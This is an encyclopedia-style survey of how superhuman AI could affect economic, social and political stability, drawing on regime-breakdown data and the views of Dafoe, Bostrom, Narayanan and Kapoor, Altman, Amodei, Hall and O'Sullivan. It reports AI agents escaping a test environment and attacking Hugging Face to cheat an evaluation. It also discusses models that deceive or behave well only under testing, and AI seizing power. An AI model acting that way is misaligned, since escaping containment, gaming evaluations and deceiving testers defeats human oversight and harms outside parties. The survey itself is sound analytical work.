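# Social and political stability in a world where machines outperform humans in intelligence

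## What stability means, and how it has depended on human dominance

Social and political stability under advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a topic in political science, economics and AI governance. It concerns what would happen to economies, societies and states if machines outperformed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such machines would be *superhuman AI*, and *superintelligence* usually means AI that greatly exceeds any human. Nobody has observed a society that contains such machines, so researchers argue from older cases, such as coups, industrial revolutions and ministers who knew more than their kings. Some expect disruption that people can survive and correct, while others expect a permanent loss of human control.

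Every existing institution developed under *human dominance*, the condition in which humans are the most capable agents and so hold the decisive means of production, force and persuasion. The people who designed parliaments, armies, tax offices and markets could take this condition for granted.

### Four kinds of stability

*Stability* means the capacity of an economy, society or political order to absorb shocks and keep its main functions and rules. An economy is stable if people can keep producing, trading and getting paid through a shock, and a fall in national output is the usual sign that they cannot. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) catalogued more than 1,900 political regimes between 1789 and 2016 and found that slow or negative growth also predicts a higher chance of regime breakdown.

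Social stability is the ability of people to live together and settle their quarrels without force. Mass unrest is the sign that it has failed. Jong-A-Pin, in *On the measurement of political instability and its impact on economic growth*, analyzed many indicators statistically and found that mass civil protest is a separate dimension of instability from politically motivated aggression and from trouble within or against the regime. Riots are a better measure of unrest than protests, because protest counts can include peaceful demonstrations, which are a normal part of democratic life. Curvale (2023), in *Measuring Latin American political instability since independence*, criticizes many indexes for grouping such demonstrations with revolutions and coups.

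A political order is stable as long as its way of choosing and replacing rulers survives challenges. A coup is the clearest sign that it has not survived. Curvale reports 236 coups worldwide between 1950 and 1999, 51 of them in Latin America.

The international order that superhuman AI would disturb is already under strain. International stability breaks down in war, which researchers commonly define as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a database of organised violence, records 13 wars in 2025, the most since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the records began in 1946.

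### Governments, regimes and rules

Political scientists have never agreed on what "political stability" means. *Stability, Crisis and Breakdown* (Svensson, 1986) describes a survey by Leon Hurwitz that found five approaches, including the absence of violence, the long life of governments, a legitimate constitution and the absence of structural change. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the different things that are supposed to be stable.

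Governments can fall often while the regime remains stable. Sanders and Herman (1977) compared 20 countries in *The stability and survival of governments in western democracies* and judged that the nature of the regime was widely accepted in all of them, even Italy, where post-war governments had lasted about ten months on average. Brazil's parliamentary monarchy went through 36 cabinets between 1847 and 1889 without an institutional breakdown. Curvale, following the historian Boris Fausto, explains that the opposition had no need to take up arms because it always had a chance of a turn in office. Turnover may even help regimes last. In data from the political scientist Adam Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), democracies were most durable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two.

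Djuve and colleagues define a regime as the set of formal or informal rules that are essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. A regime can therefore survive a change of leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* opens with the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. His killers hoped to end the secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same leadership group and the regime continued.

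Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. But a new constitution may only ratify an existing regime, and a regime may fall while its formal institutions survive. Iran's monarchy survived the 1953 coup, for example, but the coup removed an elected prime minister who held real power and left the Shah ruling personally. Djuve and colleagues therefore count a new regime from that date, while an earlier dataset by Geddes, Wright and Frantz has a single Iranian regime from 1925 to 1979. Over the country-years that both cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes and the earlier dataset has 487. The counts differ because the thresholds for a new regime differ, so a forecast that AI will "destabilise" politics means little unless the forecaster specifies what would become unstable and how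 much change would count as instability.

Svensson adopts Keith Dowding and Richard Kimber's definition of stability, under which a political object is stable when it has the capacity to prevent threats from forcing a change in the features that identify it. Stability in this sense differs from an absence of change. A state that would collapse at some number *R* of riots a week is unstable with respect to that level of violence even in years when nobody riots, which Svensson calls latent instability. Svensson also distinguishes transformation, in which a crisis forces some of the identifying features to change, from breakdown, in which it forces all of them to change. Germany's Weimar Republic went through a transformation between 1930 and 1932, from parliamentary rule to government by presidential decree, before democracy broke down.

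An institution's long survival under human dominance is weak evidence that it could withstand machines more capable than its members, because it has never faced such machines. Dowding and Kimber hold that a change that a political object accepts voluntarily does not prove instability, even when it breaks completely with the past. Their definition is awkward to apply to AI, because citizens could freely hand every public decision to machines without that counting as instability.

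A stable order is not necessarily a good one. Curvale tries to include some of the good in the definition of stability by requiring predictable rules and at least a little tolerated opposition. Curvale therefore does not call a quiet dictatorship stable, because its rules depend on one man's mood. But a dictatorship with automated administration might be quite predictable. It is clearer to use "stable" only to describe capacity, and to judge separately whether the order is good.

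### What human dominance has supplied

Rulers have needed people to work, fight, staff offices and pay taxes. Each need gives the governed some *leverage*, meaning that they can withhold something or harm the ruler's interests, which gives the ruler a reason to treat them well. Workers can strike, taxpayers can evade taxes, officials can stall or leak, and soldiers can refuse to fire.

How much of modern liberty rests on this leverage is disputed. Allan Dafoe, in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, suggests that people gained wellbeing and freedom after the industrial revolution because machinery made their labour more productive and because national power came to depend on an educated, free and supportive citizenry. AI could end that two-hundred-year trend if it replaces more labour than it assists and if governments need less support. Dafoe adds that a commander with autonomous weapons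 would not need to pass an order to shoot civilians through officers who might object. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, similarly argue that a regime with automated security and surveillance could sustain itself without support from the wider elite or the public, and keep a larger share of national output.

Przeworski models more precisely why election losers accept defeat peacefully, using two parties who toss a coin for office. The winner takes a share *x* of the available benefits, more than half, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. Let *e* be the chance that the incumbent wins the next toss, and *V* the present value of continuing under the rules after this round. The winner then expects *D*<sub>W</sub> = *x* + *V*<sub>W</sub>(*e*, *x*) and the loser *D*<sub>L</sub> = (1 − *x*) + *V*<sub>L</sub>(1 − *e*, *x*). If they fought instead, they would expect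 *R*<sub>W</sub> and *R*<sub>L</sub>. Peace holds when *D*<sub>W</sub> > *R*<sub>W</sub> and *D*<sub>L</sub> > *R*<sub>L</sub>. The loser waits for another chance to win, and the winner allows another toss because usurping power would provoke costly resistance.

Voting improves on a coin toss because it carries information about force. If all citizens are equally strong or equally armed, the count roughly forecasts who would win a civil war. Przeworski concedes that votes no longer forecast this once war becomes professional and technical, though they still show who would be angry and about what. Superhuman AI would further weaken the link between votes and force. A party that controlled machine soldiers could expect much more from fighting, so *R*<sub>W</sub> might exceed *D*<sub>W</sub>, in which case it would have no reason to hold the next election. The other side's *R*<sub>L</sub> would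 fall so low that it would accept almost any terms.

An even spread of force among citizens cannot be the whole explanation for why democracies survive, because rich democracies have lasted through a long period of professional, technical warfare. When Przeworski wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power), the level of Argentina in 1976. But the professional armies of these countries were made up of people with families among the voters, and the countries' wealth came from the voters' work, so we cannot use this record to separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing people.

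Human dominance has also let people understand and correct their institutions. An auditor can follow a company's books because someone of similar ability kept them. Judges, journalists and opposition politicians also have similar abilities to the people they watch, and work at roughly the same speed. If machines ran the institutions, people might no longer be able to find and correct their failures, even if every citizen could still vote.

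### The most capable party is not always in control

Rulers have often depended on people who understood finance, war or law far better than they did. Dafoe mentions the Grand Vizier, a monarch's chief adviser, and the general staff, the professional officers who plan a country's wars. Shareholders likewise own firms whose accounts they could not prepare. So losing their dominance in intelligence would not by itself cause humans to lose control.

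Such arrangements have a mixed record. Dafoe recalls John F. Kennedy's struggles with the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cuban Missile Crisis and Barack Obama's with military leaders over troop requests for Afghanistan. Both presidents stayed in command, but Enron's managers misrepresented the company's finances with the help of the accounting firm that should have caught them. In Djuve and colleagues' data, coups are one of the two most common ways for a regime to end; the other is change guided by the incumbents.

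The comparison may also fail outright. Economists use the term "principal–agent problem" for the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the interests of a principal, such as an owner or a minister. Ordinarily the agent's advantage is having more information. Dafoe argues that an advanced AI agent could also be vastly more intelligent than the principal, who might not know what questions to ask or have the concepts to understand the answers. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a related case, in which a decision-maker cannot follow a technical argument and must treat AI as a black box about which accredited experts make cryptic and conflicting claims.

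A vizier has other weaknesses that a machine may lack. He can be in only one place, he depends on hundreds of people to carry out his orders, and he has rivals at court who understand his work and would gladly expose him. A ruler who cannot judge the advice can still have one expert challenge another. That might work with AI systems from rival makers, whose aims differ. It would work much less well if copies of one system gave the advice, checked it and carried it out.

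### Five meanings of instability, and the opposite danger

People who predict instability from superhuman AI may mean any of five things. The mildest is *turbulence*, meaning frequent or severe disruption from which institutions can still recover under human direction. Order may also break down, so that courts, police or payments stop working and nobody has the authority to restart them. A general, a company or an AI system with aims of its own may seize power, possibly without any public unrest. In *gradual disempowerment*, nobody has to seize power, but humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in them. Finally, states may fight wars over AI or with it.

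Measures that protect against one kind of instability can worsen another. A police force with superhuman surveillance would be good at preventing a breakdown of order, but it would also be useful to anyone who wants to seize power.

*Lock-in* is the opposite danger. It is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody inside it can change any longer. By Dowding and Kimber's definition, a locked-in tyranny would be very stable.

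Speed and reversibility are separate questions, and forecasts often run them together. Dafoe's chapter contains an example for each combination.

| | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | A new technology displaces workers, who later find other work | Competition wears away values such as privacy and equality until nobody can restore them |
| **Sudden** | A "flash crash" wipes out vast market value in minutes, and prices then recover | Automated forces escalate a crisis faster than leaders can manage, and great powers fight a nuclear war |

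A case can move from one column to the other. Job displacement is recoverable only while workers can find other work. If machines take that work too, the same layoffs belong in the right-hand column. The table does not cover severity, which is a separate question. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet many of the states it wrecked rebuilt their institutions within a generation. *Catastrophe* therefore refers only to harm on a vast scale, or a loss of human control, that nobody can reverse.

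### Dafoe's risk clusters and the old problem of political order

Dafoe sorts the extreme risks of AI into four clusters, one of which groups turbulence with inequality and authoritarianism. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If it declines and a few winners take most of what remains, the relative equality that supports democracy may erode. AI-filtered communication could also make people more polarised and easier to manipulate. These shocks could destabilise the social order and create an opening for radical alternatives, as in earlier technological revolutions. A totalitarian regime that came to power this way could then use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to stay there, so a disruption that looked recoverable could end in lock-in.

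The historical data only partly support this chain. Djuve and colleagues found that economic trouble is associated with regime breakdown, but also that high incomes and fast growth protect regimes, and AI may well bring both. Much depends on who gets the income. In most of the growth they could study, firms still needed workers. A boom that bypassed most of the population might protect a regime less.

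Great-power war is a separate cluster of risks. AI could speed up escalation into what Dafoe, borrowing a term from Paul Scharre, calls a "flash war". It could also give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power between states quickly enough to tempt one of them to act. Another cluster is value erosion, in which rivalry pushes competitors to give up things people value when keeping them reduces performance. Safety is the most obvious example. Critics answer that centuries of competition have left humanity better off. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the neolithic revolution, when people took up farming, and that the later gains may have depended on the value of human labour. Dafoe is unsure how dangerous a slow process is, because people have more time to notice it and coordinate but less reason to attend to it on any given day.

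The remaining cluster covers control, alignment and political order. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims match those of the humans it affects. Many people find it implausible that an AI system could get out of control, so Dafoe starts with the familiar problem of controlling powerful entities within society, such as armies, corporations and political parties. Societies have always faced this problem and have never fully solved it. Their solutions are a patchwork that fails from time to time, as in corporate fraud, military coups and unaccountable governments. Controlling AI is an analogous task, and Dafoe expects the two problems to intertwine because AI will strengthen some of the entities that societies already struggle to control.

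This recasting lets AI researchers draw on long experience with oversight, transparency rules, whistleblower protection and representation. It also removes an easy reassurance, because the old problem was hard even when everyone involved was human. Its weakness, which the comparison with viziers shares, is that each of these devices relies on overseers who can understand what they see or on insiders who will talk.

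### What is distinctive about policy for superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues consider the extreme case in which superintelligence arrives this century and cheap machines can then do almost all human work. They assume this without arguing that it is likely. Early systems may quickly build better ones, in what is called an *intelligence explosion*, and economic growth may rise by several orders of magnitude. They ask how this should change policy for people whose politics differ.

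Bostrom and colleagues call their method a "vector field" approach, because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. Someone who thinks the state should give economic equality weight *X* today should favor weight *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) in the special circumstances *Y* of a machine intelligence revolution. The method is useful only if *f* has some pattern across ideologies, rather than being a lookup table with a separate answer for each. They find enough of a pattern to list desirable features for policy, under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process.

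The paper lists stability, which it calls "non-turbulence", under efficiency. Fast change weakens existing agreements and makes long-range planning harder. Governments may rush through bad rules or let good ones become outdated, and the danger is greater between states, where a considered norm or treaty usually takes years or decades. Under allocation, the paper describes two ways a revolution could redistribute wealth and power. *Concentration* makes their distribution more unequal, while *permutation* makes future rank depend less on present rank, so that today's rich and powerful may end up at the bottom. Someone who cares only about equality might not mind permutation, but nearly everyone with something to lose has reason to want continuity.

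Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving every person on Earth $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require the economy to grow 50- to 75-fold, about six doublings. At that point even slight generosity would do enormous good, and whether the powerful shared anything would matter more than how much they shared. Fairness is another reason to share, since a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would also bear part of the risk.

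If digital minds gained the vote and could copy themselves, they could greatly outnumber human voters, a problem with no real precedent in politics. A democracy would then have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

In discussing process, Bostrom and colleagues return to consent. A "super-persuader", an AI system able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, would make consent a poor test of whether a deal was acceptable. They suggest that consent might count only if the human had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the transaction. The same doubt applies to Dowding and Kimber's rule about voluntary change, because a people's willingness to give up its institutions would prove very little if it had listened to super-persuaders.

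The items on the list conflict with each other more than the paper's table of them suggests. Continuity favours slow and lawful change, but Bostrom and colleagues also want the capacity to make constitutional changes quickly and to impose global arrangements much faster than states negotiate treaties, or else some means of slowing AI down. The sharpest conflict concerns what they call conditional stabilisation, the ability to intervene in time if the world would otherwise destroy itself, for instance because AI had made some doomsday weapon cheap to build. This might be done through intensive global surveillance or a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can, by definition, also prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

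## The view that change will be disruptive but manageable

Many writers expect advanced AI to cause disruption that people can repair, rather than catastrophe. They disagree about how fast and how dangerous the change will be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expects very fast change that people will get used to in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expects a dangerous period that humanity can survive. The film-maker and technology investor Charles Ferguson forecast long instability in a January 2025 Irish Examiner column headlined *AI's murky future to bring many years of instability*. The Stanford political economist Andy Hall thinks AI could strengthen the institutions that have to cope with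 it, as he writes in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026).

| | Pace of change | Can people undo the damage? | Who stays in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow, over decades | Mostly, if governments prepare | People and organisations, who decide where to use AI |
| Altman | Very fast, but it feels ordinary | Yes, once developers have solved alignment | Users, within limits that society sets |
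| Amodei | Fast, perhaps within a year or two | Not all of it, if humanity handles the passage badly | Humans, if they prove mature enough |
| Ferguson | Rapid progress and many years of upheaval | No extinction soon | Existing institutions, which are responding badly |
| Hall | Faster than governments can follow | Yes, but not at the pace of earlier recoveries | Citizens if they write the rules in time, otherwise AI companies |

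### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They distinguish *invention*, developing new AI methods, from *innovation*, building products with those methods, and *adoption*, when a person or firm decides to use them. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require new laws and changes in how firms are organised. Laboratories can invent quickly, but the later stages depend on people, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause sudden economic change.

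Electrification is their main precedent. Drawing on the economist Paul David, they report that electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training.

Where errors are dangerous, adoption is slower still. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions could partly reflect a diagnosis the doctor had already made. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but a similar loop of practice and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars, because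 mistakes on real roads can kill people.

This argument fits hospitals, firms and public agencies, which answer to regulators and lose money when systems fail, but it fits criminals much less well. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission for forecasting political order, since citizens' leverage over rulers has come partly from rulers' need for human soldiers.

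### Control without superior intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control even of AI far more advanced than today's. They think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to measure and prefer *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

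Narayanan and Kapoor divide the loss of human control into two steps. AI systems first become more capable, and then capable systems acquire power. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the second step, so they try to make powerful systems benign through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from acquiring power, mostly with methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before and during use, monitors watch for odd behaviour, and circuit breakers stop the system at a set threshold. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because the person would start approving decisions without scrutiny or the system would lose out to a competitor that skipped the check.

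A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI that seizes the world's resources because somebody told it to make paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations trust systems with important decisions only after they have handled smaller ones well. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would shut it down. This is a good answer for systems that make mistakes, but a system that behaved well only while people were testing it would pass the smaller tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they call it an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals.

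An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in the article, noted that the agents were pursuing a task that humans had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down. But the incident is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly from deployment, because the agents harmed an outside company during a test, when the factors that slow adoption did not apply.

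### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to aim at *resilience*, a system's capacity to absorb shocks while keeping essentially the same function and identity. They take the definition from Marchant and Stevens, who add that a resilience approach does not necessarily try to preserve stability or equilibrium. It accepts that change is inevitable and adapts in ways that protect the system's core values and functions. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this means protecting the free press, fair labour markets and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, requiring reports of AI failures and hardening likely targets of attack. They expect these measures to be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

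Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals are gambles, because openly released models and several competing regulators would spread power among people but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They reject *nonproliferation*, or limits on who can obtain powerful AI, because they think governments could not enforce it and that it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They admit that defence against a rogue superintelligence calls for central control, the kind of concentrated power that has to be prevented to guard against people misusing AI.

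In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to a critic who accepted their economics but wanted restrictions on what AI companies can release. Stephen Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with them, summarises their argument that extraordinary measures respond to anticipated harm before anyone has demonstrated it, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for the forecast that change will be manageable, which depended partly on this investment.

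### Predictions that could prove it wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, but they make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in both tasks is unavoidable and skilled humans are already near the limit. Existing experiments do not settle the question about persuasion because the subjects had little to lose, in some cases only a £20 bonus that would go to charity instead.

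The persuasion test matters more for political order. If AI could persuade most people to act against their own interests, elections would no longer protect voters and consent would mean little, as Bostrom and colleagues fear in their discussion of super-persuaders.

Both tests are hard to fail. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that advances in AI will often improve the human side of the comparison too. A human team that can use any AI it likes can hardly lose to AI, even if its members contribute nothing. They concede that in chess, a person paired with a program can now do little better than defer to it. A more informative test would measure how much worse the team's forecasts become without the humans.

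They also make predictions that are easier to check. They expect adoption in high-stakes work to stay slow and a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. In the *Guide*, they predict that the world in 2027 will look pretty much as it did in 2025. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, so their view shouldn't be treated as a cautious midpoint between extremes.

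Their treatment of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has shifted. The *Guide* argued that limits outside the machines would hold even then, and conceded only in a footnote that self-improvement would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. Narayanan's conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity comes, for instance through self-improvement. Narayanan still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. In October he appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), to make the case that past technological revolutions provide a road map for this one.

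### Fast change that people get used to

Altman expects the rapid change that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. He writes that the "takeoff" has started and that AI may let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. Robots that build other robots could speed up physical production in the same way. In the version of the *singularity* popularized by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, machine intelligence overtakes humanity in a clear break with the past, and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman's singularity is gentle because people keep adjusting to it. For example, they marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon ask when it will write a novel.

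Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. He predicts that a new social contract will emerge from many small changes over decades. He imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at modern work and sees people with plenty of food playing games. He thinks future jobs may look just as fake to us and still satisfy the people who do them.

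Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential looks this way from every point on the curve, because if capability is *C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*kt*</sup>, it multiplies by the same factor *e*<sup>*k*</sup> every year. But people can get used to a technology long before they can govern it, and smooth progress does not make legislating any faster. If a parliament needs three years to write a law, capability grows by a factor of *e*<sup>3*k*</sup> in the meantime, which is manageable or hopeless depending on *k*.

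In the essay, Altman's optimism about recovery also depends on the order of two steps. He says developers must first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. After that, he wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, and he trusts society to learn from its mistakes. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society, but he leaves open how society would set them.

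The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. The objection has force, since the gentle part of Altman's story begins only after somebody has solved alignment. Altman has not become more worried in public. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in an interview days after the Hugging Face attack, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that superintelligence would be hugely positive for the world.

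### A passage that humanity might not survive

Amodei takes his title from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He calls the coming period a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and finds it deeply unclear whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He still believes humanity can prevail, and he dismisses the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling.

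Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further off.

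Amodei and Narayanan both expect disruption that people can handle, but they disagree about what people would be handling. Amodei compares AI to a country, and Narayanan compares it to the electric motor. Unlike a motor, a country may have interests opposed to those of its neighbours, and whoever rules it may use it against them. Accordingly, only Amodei treats catastrophe as a central possibility.

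Amodei's defences start with voluntary measures by AI companies. He also wants governments to make rules that bind everyone, but thinks these should be simple and no more burdensome than necessary, because regulation often backfires and the sceptics may be right. He sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be needed, but would wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before taking it. This plan works only if the evidence appears before any irreversible harm and leaves time to pass a law. There may be little time if his own shorter estimate of when powerful AI will arrive is correct.

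Ferguson is more pessimistic about institutions and says less about the long-term outcome. Ferguson compares AI to the first Industrial Revolution and expects "neither nirvana nor human extinction" any time soon. In Ferguson's view, instability results from political failure, since most of the major risks are going unaddressed. For example, phone navigation has already turned driving for a living into mindless gig work, and self-driving cars will eliminate the jobs altogether. Ferguson also expects AI to eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or surpass human intellect. The forecast of no extinction "soon" therefore applies to the period before superhuman AI and leaves open what happens afterward.

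### AI as a repair kit for institutions

Hall agrees that existing institutions are brittle and wants to rebuild them with AI. He compares AI to the printing press, which the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet credited with the Enlightenment and the rise of modern democracy. The press made information easier to get, and AI also makes it easier to find and analyse. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs and contest power.

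He divides the work into three layers. The first is better information, which would make voters and officials smarter. The second is better representation, through an AI delegate for each citizen that would watch the school board, claim unclaimed benefits and track what politicians do between elections. The third is governance, which would keep the delegates loyal to citizens. If machines come to run institutions too fast for any human to audit, citizens with machines of their own might still keep up.

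Hall's own research shows how far away this is. AI models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read its website but very little from established newspapers. Agents that did repetitive, grinding work were more likely to take on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. An AI adviser on shareholder votes matched the professionals quite well until someone reworded the proposals slightly. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing.

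Hall considers these design problems that researchers can solve, but ownership is a harder one. An AI company can alter every delegate that runs on its model, so a citizen who wants to file a complaint against the company cannot be sure that the delegate will act for them. Hall describes the companies' published principles as memos from enlightened leaders, because the same company writes, interprets and enforces them and can rewrite them tomorrow. He suggests a constitutional convention for AI and conditional promises, in which a company agrees to accept outside reviewers with the authority to halt its work once its competitors accept them too. In *Import AI 451*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agrees that a good outcome requires deliberate effort and wants regulation to make AI companies more transparent.

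Hall would also use geopolitical forecasting as a test, but he, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, hopes AI will do well. Success in prediction markets would be strong evidence that an AI has the political reasoning his programme needs. If it beat the best human teams by a wide margin, that would also refute one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main predictions.

### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks the whole discussion of superintelligence serves the people who lead it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he points out that the people who warn most loudly about it are also building it. He argues that their warnings make them look like reluctant guardians of humanity, a role that requires enormous capital, light regulation and decisions by a small group. Calling superintelligence inevitable makes their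 choices look like a force of nature. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm.

O'Sullivan cites the example of November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it had invested billions in the company and offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned.

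The charge applies most strongly to Altman, who writes that the takeoff has started, and Amodei, who calls the passage inevitable. Both run companies that gain when investors and governments believe such statements. The charge hardly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also regard the direction of technology as a choice and worry about concentrated power. Politicians have since adopted the language. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a September speech in which Donald Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of AI and declared that whoever wins it "wins". Describing AI as a race with a single prize can make any proposal to slow down look like accepting defeat.

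A forecast can be true even if the forecaster profits from it. O'Sullivan notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a poor guide to the present, because even Narayanan says that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly. The warnings also do not always favour the companies. O'Sullivan's own examples of misplaced attention include an American executive order that required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government.

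The objection is stronger when it concerns who manages the change. People could remain in charge of AI while most of them had no say in it. O'Sullivan makes three proposals that don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives: giving citizens' assemblies real authority over uses such as facial recognition, letting workers take part in decisions about the software that manages them, and putting key computing resources under public or cooperative ownership.

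### Whether earlier technologies are a guide

Narayanan and Kapoor's electric factories, Altman's industrial workers and Hall's printing press all support the inference that societies will absorb this technology because they absorbed earlier ones. Those earlier transitions involved a good deal of suffering. Hall lists troubles that followed the press, including riots, mass slaughter, book burning and war, and estimates that people took about two centuries to work through them. He doubts that they can take that long this time. Narayanan and Kapoor note the harsh conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. Institutions recovered in both cases, so the disruption counts as turbulence, but many of the people who suffered died before the recovery.

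Recovery has also been easier where people could tell what had caused the harm. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

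The inference also rests on a seldom-stated premise that humans remained necessary through each past disruption. Electric factories still needed workers, and the states that the printing press destabilised still needed soldiers and taxpayers. Displaced people could therefore move to new work, and they kept enough leverage to press for better treatment. If machines can do both the old work and the new, displaced people will have neither new work to move to nor that leverage.

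Narayanan and Kapoor defend the premise on economic grounds. They argue that whatever machines take over becomes cheap, so value shifts to tasks that nobody has automated yet, and people move to those tasks, above all to controlling AI. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) replies that the argument depends on whether AI will come to cover the full range of human ability, including managing other AIs. A company can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train its next model on the recordings. The existence of this method does not prove that it would work for every job, but it does expose a gap in the defence, because work that is merely not automated yet will protect people only for a while.

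Altman writes that people are hard-wired to care about other people and do not care much about machines. This reason for expecting change to be manageable could hold even if machines were better at everything. Chess audiences, for example, still follow human champions whom any good program would beat. Such a preference could preserve many jobs and the status that comes with them, but it would do much less to preserve citizens' political leverage. A government with automated factories to tax and automated forces to defend it could withstand a strike by anyone whose work only other citizens want.

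## The view that law and trade can keep humans secure

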